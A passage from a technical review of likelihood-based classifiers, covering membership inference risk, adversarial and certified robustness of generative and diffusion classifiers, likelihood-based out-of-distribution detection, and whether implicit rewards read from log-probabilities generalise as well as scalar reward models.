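Modelling the input also creates a privacy risk. In a membership inference attack, someone uses a model's outputs to work out whether a particular text was in its training data. *The Hidden Cost of Modeling p(x)* (Makroo, Kasa and colleagues, 2025) argues that likelihood-based classifiers are more vulnerable to this attack because their outputs can reveal how probable the model considers the text itself, as well as its label.

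Suppose a model assigns a new comment log-likelihoods of −412 under "toxic" and −415 under "harmless", and a comment from its training data −350 and −353 (invented figures). With equal priors, both comments have a 95% probability of being toxic, so only the raw scores show that the model assigns the training comment a much higher likelihood under either label. Makroo and colleagues prove that an attacker who sees the raw scores for every label can do at least as well as one who sees only the probabilities.

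The researchers trained classifiers from scratch on nine text datasets and attacked them in several ways. They measured success by AUROC, the chance that an attack ranks a random training text above a random new one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The strongest attack that used only probabilities and true labels averaged 0.81 against the label-first language model, 0.76 against text diffusion, 0.62 against the discriminative encoder and 0.56 against the masked language model. Attacks that used raw scores worked better on every model. Hiding the raw scores therefore helps but doesn't remove the likelihood-based classifier's disadvantage.

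The position of the label matters here too. In a separate comparison of 12-layer models, the same kind of attack scored 0.77 against the label-first model and 0.55, close to guessing, against the label-last model. The attack's score rose to 0.95 when Makroo and colleagues ran the label-last model once per label and scored the whole sequence. The model had memorised its training texts, but the usual single pass reveals only the label probabilities. The researchers therefore recommend the label-last model with a single pass when privacy matters.

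Kasa and colleagues (2026) suggest that a tendency to memorise is unlikely to protect a classifier against shortcuts. That is reasonable, but memorisation doesn't seem to predict reliance on shortcuts either. Makroo and colleagues compared how differently the models scored training and test texts on five datasets, and the difference was larger for the label-last model on all five. Yet label-last GPT-2 had a higher worst-group accuracy on CivilComments than label-first GPT-2 at every size.

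## Do likelihoods help against deliberate attacks and unfamiliar inputs?

The shifts in Camelyon17 and CivilComments arise naturally, whereas an adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, often imperceptibly, to make a classifier mislabel it. A classifier may also receive inputs unlike anything in its training data, for which the best response may be to give no label. A classifier that handles one of these cases well may not handle the others well. Li and colleagues cite earlier findings that robustness to adversarial examples does not carry over to natural shifts.

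Likelihoods seem well suited to handling both attacks and unfamiliar inputs. If someone alters a photograph of a cat so that a network labels it "dog", the image still lacks the features of a dog, so a good model of p(x|dog) should assign it a low likelihood. A classifier that uses these likelihoods would then either keep the right label or have a low likelihood by which it could flag the image.

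### Handwritten digits

Researchers limit how much an attacker can change a picture. They measure brightness on a scale from 0 to 1 and cap the change to each pixel, the Euclidean length of the whole change, or the number of changed pixels.

In *Towards the first adversarially robust neural network model on MNIST* (2018), Schott, Rauber and colleagues trained a separate generative model for each digit in MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. Each model turns a short code into a picture. To classify a new picture, they searched each model for the code that best reproduces it, then chose the digit with the highest approximate likelihood. This likelihood depends on the squared distance between the picture and its reproduction, so it changes only gradually as the picture changes.

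They compared this classifier with an ordinary network and with an adversarially trained one, which had learned from altered examples. They also tested versions that first round every pixel to black or white. The table shows accuracy after the most successful of many attacks on each picture:

| Model | Each pixel changed by up to 0.3 | Euclidean length up to 1.5 | Up to 12 pixels changed |
|---|---|---|---|
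| Ordinary network | 0% | 8% | 19% |
| Ordinary network with rounding | 64% | 3% | 38% |
| Adversarially trained network | 88% | 35% | 0% |
| Likelihood-based classifier | 8% | 80% | 78% |
| Likelihood-based classifier with rounding | 77% | 39% | 82% |

The likelihood-based classifier did far better than the adversarially trained network on the two kinds of change missing from that network's training. Many of the altered digits that misled the classifier also looked ambiguous to people. But the classifier failed when every pixel could change by 0.3. Rounding accounts for most of the success in that column, since it helps the ordinary network almost as much.

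Li, Bradshaw and Sharma (2018), in *Are Generative Classifiers More Robust to Adversarial Attacks?*, found similar results for four other likelihood-based designs. These were generally more robust than comparable discriminative models, but at a change of 0.3 per pixel, the stronger of two attacks reduced all four to below 8% accuracy on digits.

They also used the likelihoods to detect attacks, rejecting pictures with a low p(x) or a low joint probability p(x, y) for the predicted label. This caught the heavily altered digits, but on photographs of aeroplanes and frogs it missed attacks that changed each pixel value by 0.1, even though people could see the changes.

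### Why photographs are harder

Neither method worked well on the full CIFAR-10 dataset, a set of small colour photographs in ten categories. Schott and colleagues' classifier reached 54% accuracy on unaltered pictures in a preliminary test, and two of the designs by Li, Bradshaw and Sharma stayed below 50%.

In *Understanding the Limitations of Conditional Generative Models* (2019), Fetaya, Jacobsen and colleagues used flow models, which compute exact likelihoods. Training on likelihood alone gave 56.8% accuracy on CIFAR-10, and adding a classification loss raised this to about 83%. They also tested an attack designed to fool the classifier while evading a likelihood-based detector. The attack never succeeded on digits but always succeeded on CIFAR-10, with changes of Euclidean length 0.13 or less.

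To find out why, they blended pairs of pictures from different categories. A blend of two digits usually had a low likelihood, as it should. Blends of two photographs had slightly higher likelihoods on average than real photographs, and the alarm flagged none of them. An attacker could therefore move a photograph from one category to another without passing through a region of low likelihood.

They next put digits on backgrounds taken from CIFAR-10. The classifier still recognised 98% of the digits, but it again assigned blends a higher likelihood than real pictures. The difficulty therefore comes from how much of the picture is unrelated to the label. For a classifier to give one of ten labels a probability of 99.999%, the log-likelihood under that label only has to be about 14 nats higher than under the others, while the log-likelihood of a whole picture runs to thousands of nats. A picture's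 likelihood under a wrong label is therefore well within the normal range.

Fetaya and colleagues also proved that even a nearly perfect density model carries no general guarantee. Their counterexample relies on the geometry of high dimensions. For example, a CIFAR-10 picture consists of 3,072 values, and in that many dimensions a ball of radius 1.01 has about 19 trillion times the volume of a ball of radius 1. Suppose class A lies almost entirely in the thin shell between the two, with 1 in 10,000 of its examples inside the inner ball. Class B lies far away, except for 1 in a million of its examples, which are also in the inner ball.

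A model that spreads class A evenly over the larger ball loses only about 0.001 nats per example compared with the true distribution. But it leaves almost no probability for class A in the inner ball, so it classifies points there as B by a margin of about 17 nats, when they are actually 100 times as likely to belong to A. An attacker can move almost any example of class A into the inner ball with a change of at most 0.01. This raises the example's likelihood, so a check for low likelihood won't flag it. Real photographs need not have this geometry, but a good fit on average can't rule it out.

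### Diffusion classifiers under attack

Diffusion models made likelihood-based classifiers accurate enough for a proper test on CIFAR-10. Chen, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Classification via a Single Diffusion Model*, tested the classifier that picks the label with the lowest denoising error. They also added a step called likelihood maximisation, which nudges the picture towards higher p(x) before classifying it. The nudge can change each value by at most 8/255, or about 0.03. The table gives accuracy on 512 test pictures:

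| Classifier | Unaltered | Each value changed by up to 8/255 | Euclidean length up to 0.5 | Small spatial distortions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discriminative, adversarially trained on changes of up to 8/255 | 93.4% | 70.9% | 69.7% | 2.9% |
| Earlier likelihood-based classifier (SBGC) | 95.0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Diffusion classifier | 93.6% | 35.9% | 77.0% | 93.6% |
| Likelihood maximisation, then discriminative | 87.9% | 71.7% | 75.0% | 87.5% |
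| Likelihood maximisation, then diffusion classifier | 89.9% | 75.7% | 82.0% | 89.5% |

The full method's main advantage is that it resists all three attacks without training on any particular one. In the second column, it beats adversarial training by only about 24 of the 512 pictures.

Bayes' rule explains only part of this success. SBGC also computes log p(x|y), using a related kind of generative model, but it failed on every attacked picture. Likelihood maximisation raised the diffusion classifier's accuracy from 35.9% to 75.7%, and it worked nearly as well when applied to pictures before a discriminative classifier saw them. Most of the protection against changes of up to 8/255 therefore seems to come from cleaning the picture. This fits the earlier evidence that much of diffusion classifiers' robustness comes from learning to restore damaged pictures.

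Chen, Dong and colleagues also derived a classifier from a theoretically optimal diffusion model. The classifier resisted every attack, but the diffusion model minimises its loss on the test pictures as well as the training pictures, so it has in effect memorised the right answers. Perfect accuracy is unsurprising because an altered picture is still closest to its own original.

Adversarial training can also help models that learn p(x, y). One such model, JEM, kept only 8.2% accuracy under attacks of size 8/255 in the same experiments. *Your Classifier Can Do More* (2025) added adversarial training to models of this type and reports 68.8%.

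### Re-tests with stronger attacks

Many defences have looked strong until someone designed an attack for them. Often, the defence had only made gradients random or hard to compute. Attackers use gradients to work out how to change each pixel to cause an error, so obscuring them can stop an attack without making the classifier more robust.

Diffusion-based purification adds noise to a picture, removes it with a diffusion model and passes the result to an ordinary classifier. *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025) used the same random draws during the attack and the test, so the attack targeted the exact function being tested. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 71.9% to 23.7%. *DiffBreak* (Kassis, Hengartner and Yu, 2024) traced much of the apparent robustness to flaws in how earlier attacks computed gradients. It also introduced an attack that makes smooth, large-scale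 changes, which denoising models find hard to remove. In *TARO* (2026), this attack reduced the accuracy of two standard purifiers to 0.0%, although newer purifiers held up substantially better. The smooth changes don't obey the 8/255 limit, so the 0.0% isn't directly comparable with the table above.

Classifiers built on the internal features of diffusion models have a similar problem. *Diffusion Models are Robust Pretrainers* (2025) proposed training small classifiers on these features without adversarial training. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) re-tested one such classifier with an attack that averages over the classifier's randomness, and accuracy fell from 46.0% to 17.3%.

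These re-tests targeted purification and frozen features, so they don't refute the diffusion classifier. Chen, Dong and colleagues anticipated the objection about randomness and found that their gradients varied very little between runs, far less than for purification. But they acknowledge that likelihood maximisation is itself a form of purification. They could compute its exact gradient only with a single cleaning step, where accuracy was 69.5%. The 75.7% figure uses five steps and an approximate gradient, so it should count as provisional until other researchers have attacked the full method with fixed randomness and smooth changes.

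### Guarantees

A certificate avoids this arms race by proving that no change below a certain size can alter the label. *Diffusion Models are Certifiably Robust Classifiers* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2024) first proved a limit on how fast a diffusion classifier's output can change with the picture. For the plain classifier, this limit cannot certify changes of Euclidean length above 0.39, and the average certified length was only 0.156.

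They obtained stronger certificates from randomised smoothing, which classifies many noisy copies of a picture and takes the most common label. If that label wins at least a share p_A of the copies and no other label wins more than p_B, the answer is safe within the radius

R = (σ/2) [Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)]

where σ is the standard deviation of the noise and Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into standard deviations of a bell curve. With σ = 0.5, p_A = 90% and p_B = 10%, the radius is 0.64. A discriminative classifier can use the same formula, but noisy copies confuse it unless it has trained on them or a denoiser cleans them first. Chen, Dong and colleagues instead derived approximate likelihoods for pictures that are already noisy.

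On CIFAR-10, their best version classified 82.2% of pictures correctly with a certified radius of 0.25, 70.7% with 0.5 and 38.2% with 1.0. The previous best method, which purified the noisy copies for a discriminative classifier, reached 76.6% at 0.25 and 37.4% at 1.0, so the advantage shrinks from 5.6 percentage points to 0.8 at the larger radius. On ImageNet pictures reduced to 64 by 64 pixels, the new method certified 46.3% at 0.25.

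These guarantees cover smaller changes than those allowed in the previous table's attacks. Changing all 3,072 values by 8/255 moves a picture a Euclidean distance of 1.74, well outside a radius of 0.5. The guarantees also take a lot of computation, because 10,000 noisy copies, 1,000 noise levels and 10 labels require at least 100 million passes through the network for each picture.

### Why a high likelihood doesn't mean a familiar input

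A likelihood-based classifier can estimate how probable an input is overall by adding up its likelihoods under the different labels, weighted by the priors:

p(x) = Σ_y p(x|y) p(y)

*Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2018) showed that we can't use likelihood alone to tell whether an input resembles the training data. In the best-known case, models trained on CIFAR-10 gave higher likelihoods to SVHN, a set of photographs of house numbers, than to CIFAR-10. For one family of flow models, the paper's analysis implies that no choice of parameters would remove the effect.

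The models' likelihoods seem to depend more on low-level statistics than on what a picture shows. *Deep Generative Models Strike Back!* (2019) notes one possible explanation, which is that the unfamiliar pictures have a similar mean but a lower variance. In a very simple model, each of a picture's 3,072 values follows a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. Leaving out a constant, the log-likelihood of a picture is minus half the sum of its squared values, which averages −1,536 for the training pictures. Pictures with the same mean and half the variance average −768, so the model gives them a much higher likelihood. A uniformly grey picture, with every value at 0, gets the highest likelihood.

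A model's samples almost never look like its most probable picture. In this example, nearly all of them have log-likelihoods within about 120 nats of −1,536. Statisticians call the region that contains nearly all samples the typical set. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, therefore proposed comparing an input's likelihood with the range seen in training and rejecting inputs whose likelihood is too high as well as those whose likelihood is too low. This test detected several of the unfamiliar datasets that a simple threshold had missed. But it still reduces a picture to one number, so it can miss an unfamiliar picture that happens to have an ordinary likelihood.

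### Subtracting the background

*Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2019) compares two models. One learns from the training data and the other from a randomly perturbed version, which keeps general background statistics but destroys much of the meaningful content. The score is

log p_main(x) − log p_background(x)

*A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) explains the idea by splitting an input into background and foreground. If both models assign the same probability to the background, that probability cancels out, leaving only the foreground.

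Suppose a house number has a log-likelihood of −5,000 under the main model and −4,900 under the background model, while a familiar photograph has −7,500 and −7,600 (invented figures). Under the main model alone, the house number scores 2,500 nats higher than the photograph. The log-likelihood ratio, which subtracts the background score from the main score, is −100 for the house number and +100 for the photograph, so it correctly ranks the familiar image higher.

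On DNA sequences, the likelihood ratio separated familiar from unfamiliar classes with an AUROC of 0.755, which is useful but far too unreliable for blocking inputs automatically.

Background also cancels in the comparison between labels, so a likelihood-based classifier can assign labels well even when its p(x) is a poor alarm.

### When to abstain

The same cancellation can make a classifier overconfident. Suppose comments of 200 tokens normally have a log-likelihood of about −600, with a standard deviation of 40. A comment of that length, in a language absent from the training data, gets −1,400 under "toxic" and −1,410 under "harmless". With equal priors, the 10-nat difference gives a 99.995% probability that it is toxic. But both likelihoods are about 20 standard deviations below normal, so the model fits the comment very poorly under either label, and the small difference between them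 probably means little. The classifier should abstain or pass the comment to a person.

Schott and colleagues made their classifier less confident on unfamiliar inputs by adding a constant η to each label's rescaled likelihood before normalising. If η is 0.1, a familiar input with rescaled likelihoods of 1 and 0.001 for two labels gets a probability of 1.1/(1.1 + 0.101), or 92%, for the first label. An unfamiliar input with likelihoods of 0.000001 and 0.000000001 has the same 1,000 to 1 ratio but gets 50%. Without the constant, both would get 99.9%. When the researchers searched for unrecognisable pictures that each model would label with at least 90% confidence, they found some for the ordinary and adversarially trained networks but none for this classifier.

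A very low p(x) is a good reason to abstain, but the house numbers and blended photographs show that a normal or high p(x) is not a reason to trust the label.

Using likelihoods on text probably requires extra care, though this is an inference from experiments on pictures and DNA. Total likelihood falls with length, so a 20-token message in an unknown language, at 7 nats per token, scores −140 and looks far more probable than an ordinary 200-token comment. Averaging over tokens removes that error, but repetitive or formulaic text would still score as very familiar, whatever its purpose. Predicting one piece at a time, as language models do, doesn't prevent the problem, since Fetaya and colleagues saw similar failures in a model that predicts pictures pixel by pixel.

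An attacker can also target the likelihood score used to flag suspicious inputs. *Adversarial Robustness of Flow-Based Generative Models* (2019) found that adversarial changes to a picture could manipulate the scores of two popular flow models. Adversarial training made the scores more robust but lowered the likelihood of unaltered pictures. Training on a mix of altered and unaltered pictures largely avoided this drop.

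## Is a reward read from log-probabilities more robust than a scalar score?

A scalar reward model and an implicit reward model can start from the same language model and learn from the same preference pairs with the same Bradley–Terry loss. They then differ only in how they compute the reward, so comparing them is a good test of whether scoring a response by its probability helps. In direct comparisons, the scalar model has usually been more accurate on responses with new wording, though the implicit model has sometimes done better on new subjects, such as code.

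The scalar reward for a response a to a prompt q is

r_scalar(q, a) = u · h(q, a)

where h(q, a) is the hidden state, the list of numbers with which the language model represents the prompt and response, and u is a list of learned weights.

The implicit reward, β ln [ π(a|q) / π_ref(a|q) ], is a sum over tokens, so each token has its own share. *Unleashing Implicit Rewards* (2026) describes how developers use this to reward single steps of an answer when they have labels only for complete answers. It also points out that training fits the ratio for whole responses, but developers then use it to score unfinished ones.

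### Why the exact words matter

Razin and colleagues derived how one training step on a chosen response a⁺ and a rejected response a⁻ changes the reward of another response a′ to a prompt q′. They froze the hidden states to simplify the algebra, so training changes only u in the scalar model and only the matrix that turns hidden states into token probabilities in the implicit model.

For the scalar model, the change is

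Δr(q′, a′) = η g · h(q′, a′) · [ h(q, a⁺) − h(q, a⁻) ]

where η is the learning rate and g = σ( r(q, a⁻) − r(q, a⁺) ), which is close to 1 when the model ranks the pair badly wrong and close to 0 when it ranks the pair confidently right. The new response gains reward if its hidden state is more like that of the chosen response than that of the rejected one. Its exact words matter only through the hidden state. Hidden states tend to encode meaning, so a model trained to reward "yes" can also learn to reward "certainly".

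For the implicit model, the change is approximately

Δr(q′, a′) ≈ η g β² [ Σₖ Σₗ ρₖₗ(a⁺) · sₖₗ(a⁺) − Σₖ Σₗ ρₖₗ(a⁻) · sₖₗ(a⁻) ]

The sums compare every position k in the new response with every position l in the training response. The term sₖₗ is the similarity (inner product) of the hidden states just before those two positions, and ρₖₗ is a coefficient between −2 and 2 that depends on the tokens there:

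ρₖₗ = [1 if the tokens match, otherwise 0] − P(new token in the training context) − P(training token in the new context) + Σ_v P(v in the training context) P(v in the new context)

If the two tokens match, ρ is positive, and similar hidden states raise the reward much as they do in the scalar model. If the tokens differ, ρ can be negative, most likely when each token would fit well in the other's place, as synonyms often would.

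One-word answers to a single prompt show the effect. Suppose the model gives "yes" a probability of 40%, "no" 30%, "sure" 20% and "nope" 10%, and takes one training step on a pair that prefers "yes" to "no". With the common factors left out, the changes are:

| Answer | ρ with the chosen "yes" | ρ with the rejected "no" | Change in reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | 0.5 | −0.4 | +0.9 |
| no | −0.4 | 0.7 | −1.1 |
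| sure | −0.3 | −0.2 | −0.1 |
| nope | −0.2 | −0.1 | −0.1 |

"Sure" means the same as "yes" but loses reward, exactly as much as "nope" does. The model has learned nothing about whether "sure" or "nope" is better.

Razin and colleagues proved that this continues throughout training if the hidden states stay fixed, every response is a single token, the learning rate is small enough, and both kinds of model can fit the training pairs perfectly. Both models then learn to rank the training pairs correctly, but the implicit model's accuracy stays at 50% on pairs of tokens that never appeared as training responses. Its reward starts at zero for every response because the trained model and the reference model are identical at first. Two unseen tokens then keep equal rewards, and the accuracy measure counts a tie as half right. The scalar model eventually ranks correctly at least those unseen pairs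 that the max-margin boundary between the training hidden states ranks correctly.

These assumptions are restrictive. Longer responses share many tokens with the training data. Ordinary training also changes the hidden states, which could lead an implicit model to treat "sure" and "yes" as similar. Razin and colleagues therefore trained all the parameters in their experiments.

### Rewording the responses

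The simplest experiment used prompts from the Persona dataset, which ask whether the model agrees with a statement. Razin and colleagues wrote four responses that agree, marked as chosen, and four that disagree. They trained both kinds of reward model on 80 prompts, starting from four small language models, then tested them on new responses with the same meanings.

Both kinds of model ranked the original responses perfectly, including on 40 new prompts. On the reworded responses, the scalar models were still perfect, but the implicit models' accuracy fell to about 2%.

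An accuracy of 2% is much worse than the 50% in the theorem, and the choice of words may explain part of the difference. Two of the four rejected responses in training began with "My judgement", while none of the chosen ones began with "My". Both of the reworded agreeing responses began with "My response would be", so an implicit model that had learned to make an opening "My" less likely would penalise them from the first word. Razin and colleagues don't discuss this possibility. It would fit their argument that the model relies on superficial tokens, but the near-zero figure would then depend on a few hand-written phrases and shouldn't be expected for paraphrases in general.

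Their larger experiments used six language models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. One set of reward models learned from 2,000 pairs in UltraFeedback, a general chat dataset. For the rewording test, GPT-4.1 paraphrased the test responses in English or translated them into French or Spanish. The new domains were mathematics and code. A second set of reward models learned from 1,000 pairs of mathematical solutions in RewardMATH. For this set, the rewording test used differently written mathematical solutions from the RewardBench benchmark, and the new domains were chat and code.

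The table gives the average accuracy at picking the better of two responses. It also includes the yes-or-no version of a generative reward model:

| Training data | Test data | Scalar | Implicit | Yes-or-no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | Same distribution | 75.2% | 64.6% | 71.4% |
| UltraFeedback | New wording or language | 66.5% | 60.2% | 66.6% |
| UltraFeedback | New domains | 62.1% | 72.0% | 61.6% |
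| RewardMATH | Same distribution | 97.1% | 97.2% | 97.9% |
| RewardMATH | New wording | 98.8% | 51.5% | 91.8% |
| RewardMATH | New domains | 50.5% | 51.7% | 56.3% |

The RewardMATH results are the clearest evidence that the scalar model is more robust to new wording. The scalar and implicit models were equally accurate on familiar data, but the implicit model's accuracy fell to near chance on solutions that were worded differently.

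The UltraFeedback results are weaker evidence for this. The scalar model was more accurate on reworded responses, including in all 18 comparisons on English paraphrases (six language models with three random seeds each), but it was already 10.6 points ahead on the original responses. Paraphrasing lowered the accuracy of both kinds of model by 6 to 7 points, and translation hurt the scalar model more. Razin and colleagues suggest that the ordinary test set is itself a mild rewording test, because its responses resemble the training responses in meaning but use different words. They may be right, but these results show that the scalar model is more accurate, not that it loses less accuracy when the wording changes.

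When tested on new domains after chat training, the implicit model beat the scalar model on two of the three test sets. It scored 73.7% against 51.3% on RewardBench mathematics and 83.0% against 75.4% on code, while the two were level on RewardMATH. The implicit model also did better on code after training on mathematics, scoring 74.0% against 60.4%. Razin and colleagues leave the reason open. Their theory explains why the scalar model might lose its advantage when both the words and the subject change, but not why the implicit model should do better.

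### Reward margins

A reward model can rank responses correctly and still give them nearly the same reward, which slows reinforcement learning. Razin and colleagues measured the reward margin, which is the average absolute difference in reward between the two responses in a pair, divided by the standard deviation of all rewards to make different scales comparable. The scalar model had a larger margin in every category. After training on UltraFeedback, for example, its margin was 1.01 on familiar data and 0.98 on reworded responses, against 0.81 and 0.76 for the implicit model.

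A large reward margin is useful only if the model favors the correct response. On RewardBench mathematics, the chat-trained scalar model had a margin of 1.09 but an accuracy of 51%, so its strong preferences were almost unrelated to correctness. Reinforcement learning on such a reward could quickly make a model worse.

### Is generating harder than verifying?

A common explanation for the implicit model's lower accuracy is that its task is harder. Its reward for a response rises with the probability of generating that response, so it might have to learn to produce correct answers, while a scalar model only has to recognise them.

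Razin and colleagues proved that an implicit reward model can learn to verify responses without becoming much better at generating correct ones. For any margin δ, the model can give every correct response a reward at least δ higher than every incorrect one, while its chance of generating a correct response rises by a factor of at most e^(δ/β). If δ equals β, this factor is about 2.7. A language model that generates a correct answer once in a million attempts could therefore become a perfect verifier and still generate one fewer than three times in a million.

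The bound is less informative for large margins. With β at 0.01, the value in their experiments, a margin of 1 allows a factor of e^100, which rules out very little. Their experiment is more convincing. It uses Hamiltonian cycles, routes through a network that visit every point once and return to the start. Such routes are easy to check but generally believed to be hard to find. They trained reward models on 1,000 networks of ten points, each with one valid and one invalid route. On 200 new networks, the implicit models told the routes apart with 99.3% accuracy, slightly better than the scalar models' 98.0%. When asked to produce routes, the implicit models produced no valid ones, even for the training networks.

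The researchers tested two other explanations on UltraFeedback with an 8-billion-parameter model. The first was that an implicit reward depends on hidden states from the middle of a response, which might be misleading because they don't capture its full meaning. But a scalar model that averaged the hidden states over the whole response behaved much like an ordinary scalar model. The second was that the implicit reward uses a reference model, but removing it made little difference.

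The yes-or-no model also supports their account. Like an implicit reward model, it takes its reward from a token probability, but the token is always "Yes", so the response affects the reward only through the hidden state. Razin and colleagues derived how its reward changes after a training step and found that the change depends on the similarity of hidden states, much as in the scalar model. The yes-or-no model also ranked the reworded Persona responses perfectly.

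### Other comparisons

Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024) had already found, in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, that the implicit rewards from direct preference optimisation (DPO) generalise less well than scalar reward models. DPO trains a language model directly on preference pairs, mainly to improve its responses, and the implicit reward is a by-product.

Researchers trained three language models on each of three preference datasets, then tested them on that dataset and five others. On the dataset used for training, the scalar reward model and the implicit reward read from log-probabilities were about equally accurate, with the scalar model ahead in 52% of the experiments. On the other datasets, the scalar model was ahead in more than 90% of the experiments, but the differences were modest. Across five kinds of distribution shift, the implicit reward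 was 3% less accurate on average and 7% less accurate at most.

Lin and colleagues also tested the models on new prompts and on new responses separately. For new prompts, they trained on summaries of Reddit posts and tested on summaries of news articles. For new responses, they kept the prompts but had a different language model answer them. The scalar model did better in both cases.

The result on news articles seems to conflict with the finding that implicit rewards do as well or better in new domains. But moving from Reddit to news is a smaller change than moving from chat to mathematics or code, and Lin and colleagues did not test reasoning or code. They also trained the two kinds of reward model with different learning rates and numbers of passes through the data. Razin and colleagues' comparison is better controlled because they used the same settings for both kinds and checked that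 they fitted the training data about equally well.

Lin and colleagues then used each reward to label new responses for two further rounds of DPO. The language model's length-adjusted win rate against GPT-4 rose from 10.1% to 13.9% with the scalar reward and to 11.1% with the implicit one. Even a small difference in accuracy can therefore matter in training.

*RM-Bench* (2024), by contrast, found that reward models trained with DPO did better than scalar ones. The benchmark tested nearly 40 reward models on whether they notice subtle errors and resist the influence of style. Even the best models struggled to beat chance when style favoured the wrong response. Style is a common spurious feature, so the DPO result is some evidence against the view that implicit rewards are generally more superficial. Sensitivity to particular words and sensitivity to style may be separate weaknesses.

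### A reward from good and bad response models

None of these experiments tests a likelihood-based classifier, because the Bradley–Terry loss doesn't fit the implicit model to the good responses. If the chosen and rejected responses both start with a log-probability of −100, training could lower the first to −110 and the second to −150. With β at 0.1, the difference in reward would be 4 and the loss only about 0.02, even though the chosen response had become less likely. Fitting the model to good responses by maximum likelihood would have made the chosen response more likely.

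For a likelihood-based reward, a developer could fine-tune one copy of a language model on good responses and another on bad ones, each with the ordinary loss for predicting the next token, and score a new response by

r_ML(q, a) = ln p_good(a|q) − ln p_bad(a|q)

The log-odds that the response is good also include the prior term ln [ P(good|q) / P(bad|q) ], which depends only on the prompt. A developer can ignore it when ranking answers to the same prompt, but not when deciding whether a single answer is good enough, because good answers are rarer for hard prompts.

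This reward may well be sensitive to wording too. The formula from Razin and colleagues gives its first training step, although they don't consider this reward. If both copies start from the same language model, a small step on the chosen response changes the good model's log-probability for a new response in proportion to the formula's first double sum, and one on the rejected response changes the bad model's in proportion to the second. The change in the implicit reward is proportional to the difference between the two sums, so "sure" and "nope" would both lose 0.1, as before.

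This suggests that the sensitivity comes at least partly from adding up token probabilities, not just from the discriminative loss. However, the two rewards diverge later in training, because the factor g shrinks once the implicit model ranks a pair correctly, while the good and bad models keep learning from every token. Li and colleagues credit this persistent learning signal for the robustness of likelihood-based classifiers. It is an open question whether the good and bad models would learn from it that "sure" is a good answer.

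The closest existing test is on multiple-choice questions. In *How much do LLMs learn from negative examples?*, Hamdan and Yuret (2025) trained one small add-on to a language model on correct answers and another on incorrect ones, then chose the answer with the highest log-likelihood ratio. The table shows their results with the 7-billion-parameter model Mistral on two benchmarks, one of school science questions (ARC) and one of text completion (HellaSwag):

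| Model | ARC | HellaSwag |
|---|---|---|
| Original language model | 60.0% | 83.2% |
| Trained on correct answers only | 66.3% | 84.7% |
| Ratio of correct-answer to incorrect-answer model | 81.2% | 96.3% |

Most of the gain came from the model of incorrect answers. Increasing its training set from 64 to 128 examples added nearly 15 points on ARC, while doubling the number of correct answers added less than one point on average. The ratio worked almost as well when the original language model replaced the correct-answer model. Hamdan and Yuret argue that a model can't learn much science from a few hundred wrong answers, so it must already have had the knowledge. Accuracy peaked when the weight on the incorrect-answer model was between 0.9 and 1.0, close to the weight of 1 that Bayes' rule prescribes.

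These results show that the method can work, but they provide little evidence about its robustness. Hamdan and Yuret trained and tested on questions from the same benchmark. Wrong options in a multiple-choice test may share surface patterns, and a model of wrong answers would learn those too. They also didn't compare the method with a scalar reward model, which would have learned from the wrong answers as well. To find out whether maximum likelihood helps, researchers would need to train this reward on the same UltraFeedback and RewardMATH pairs as the scalar and implicit ones, and test it on the same reworded responses.

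Developers can also score a response by the ratio of the probabilities that two existing language models assign to it. *Dr. SoW* (2024) tried many pairs, including models with and without preference training, and measured how often the ratio picked the better response on RewardBench. Accuracy was high when one model was much better aligned with human preferences than the other, and close to 50% when the two were similarly aligned. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) warns that very unlikely tokens can distort a raw ratio. A token whose probability rises from one in a billion to one in a million adds 6.9 nats to the log-ratio, while one that rises from 1% to 90% adds only 4.5. A reward built from models of good and bad responses could have the same problem, especially with unusual wording.

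### Predicting the prompt from the response

Hamdan and Yuret also trained the incorrect-answer model on answers unrelated to the question. Even text from an unrelated dataset raised accuracy on ARC to 70%. This may be because a model trained on mismatched answers learns roughly how likely an answer is regardless of the question, p(a). The log-ratio would then be close to ln p(a|q) − ln p(a), which equals ln p(q|a) − ln p(q) by Bayes' rule. Since ln p(q) is the same for every answer to a given question, the log-ratio would rank answers by how well they predict the question.

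In *LEDOM*, Yin, Cheng and colleagues (2025) computed p(q|a) directly. They trained language models that read text backwards, predicting each token from the ones after it, and combined the result with the ordinary probability of the answer:

score = (1 − λ) ln p(a|q) + λ ln p(q|a) = ln p(a|q) − λ ln p(a) + constant

The constant λ, between 0 and 1, weights the backward model. The score penalises answers that would be likely after any prompt, as the right-hand side shows. Translation systems have used this method, called noisy-channel scoring, for years.

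Yin and colleagues had three mathematical language models write 64 solutions to each problem, then picked the one with the highest score. With the strongest model, accuracy on 500 competition problems was 80.8%, compared with 73.9% for a random pick and 78.0% when the model always chose its most probable next token. On AIME 2024, accuracy was 23.3%, against 16.7% for the most probable tokens, a difference of only two problems out of 30. The researchers did not compare the method with trained reward models, and they acknowledge that its reliability under distribution shift is unknown. Their proof that the score penalises invented reasoning assumes that such reasoning makes the prompt harder to reconstruct, which is the main thing in doubt.

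*Small Reward Models via Backward Inference* (Wang, Brahman and colleagues, 2026) uses the same idea without computing likelihoods. A small language model reads a response and writes the instruction that most plausibly led to it. The reward is the word overlap between this guess and the real instruction. If someone asks which animal symbolises the United States and the response is "pandas", the model may guess that the question was about China, and the reward would then be low.

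Wang and colleagues tested this method with 13 small models on RewardBench 2, where the task is to pick the best of four responses. The average accuracy was 34.5%, compared with 17.3% to 21.0% for the same models prompted as judges. They report an average improvement of 79.6%, but the prompted judges scored below the 25% expected from random guessing. Most of the gain came from questions that test whether a response is on topic, where the method scored 59.6%. On factuality, mathematics and precise instructions, it scored between 23% and 28%. Large commercial models gained less than two points on the on-topic questions. The comparison did not include trained reward models.

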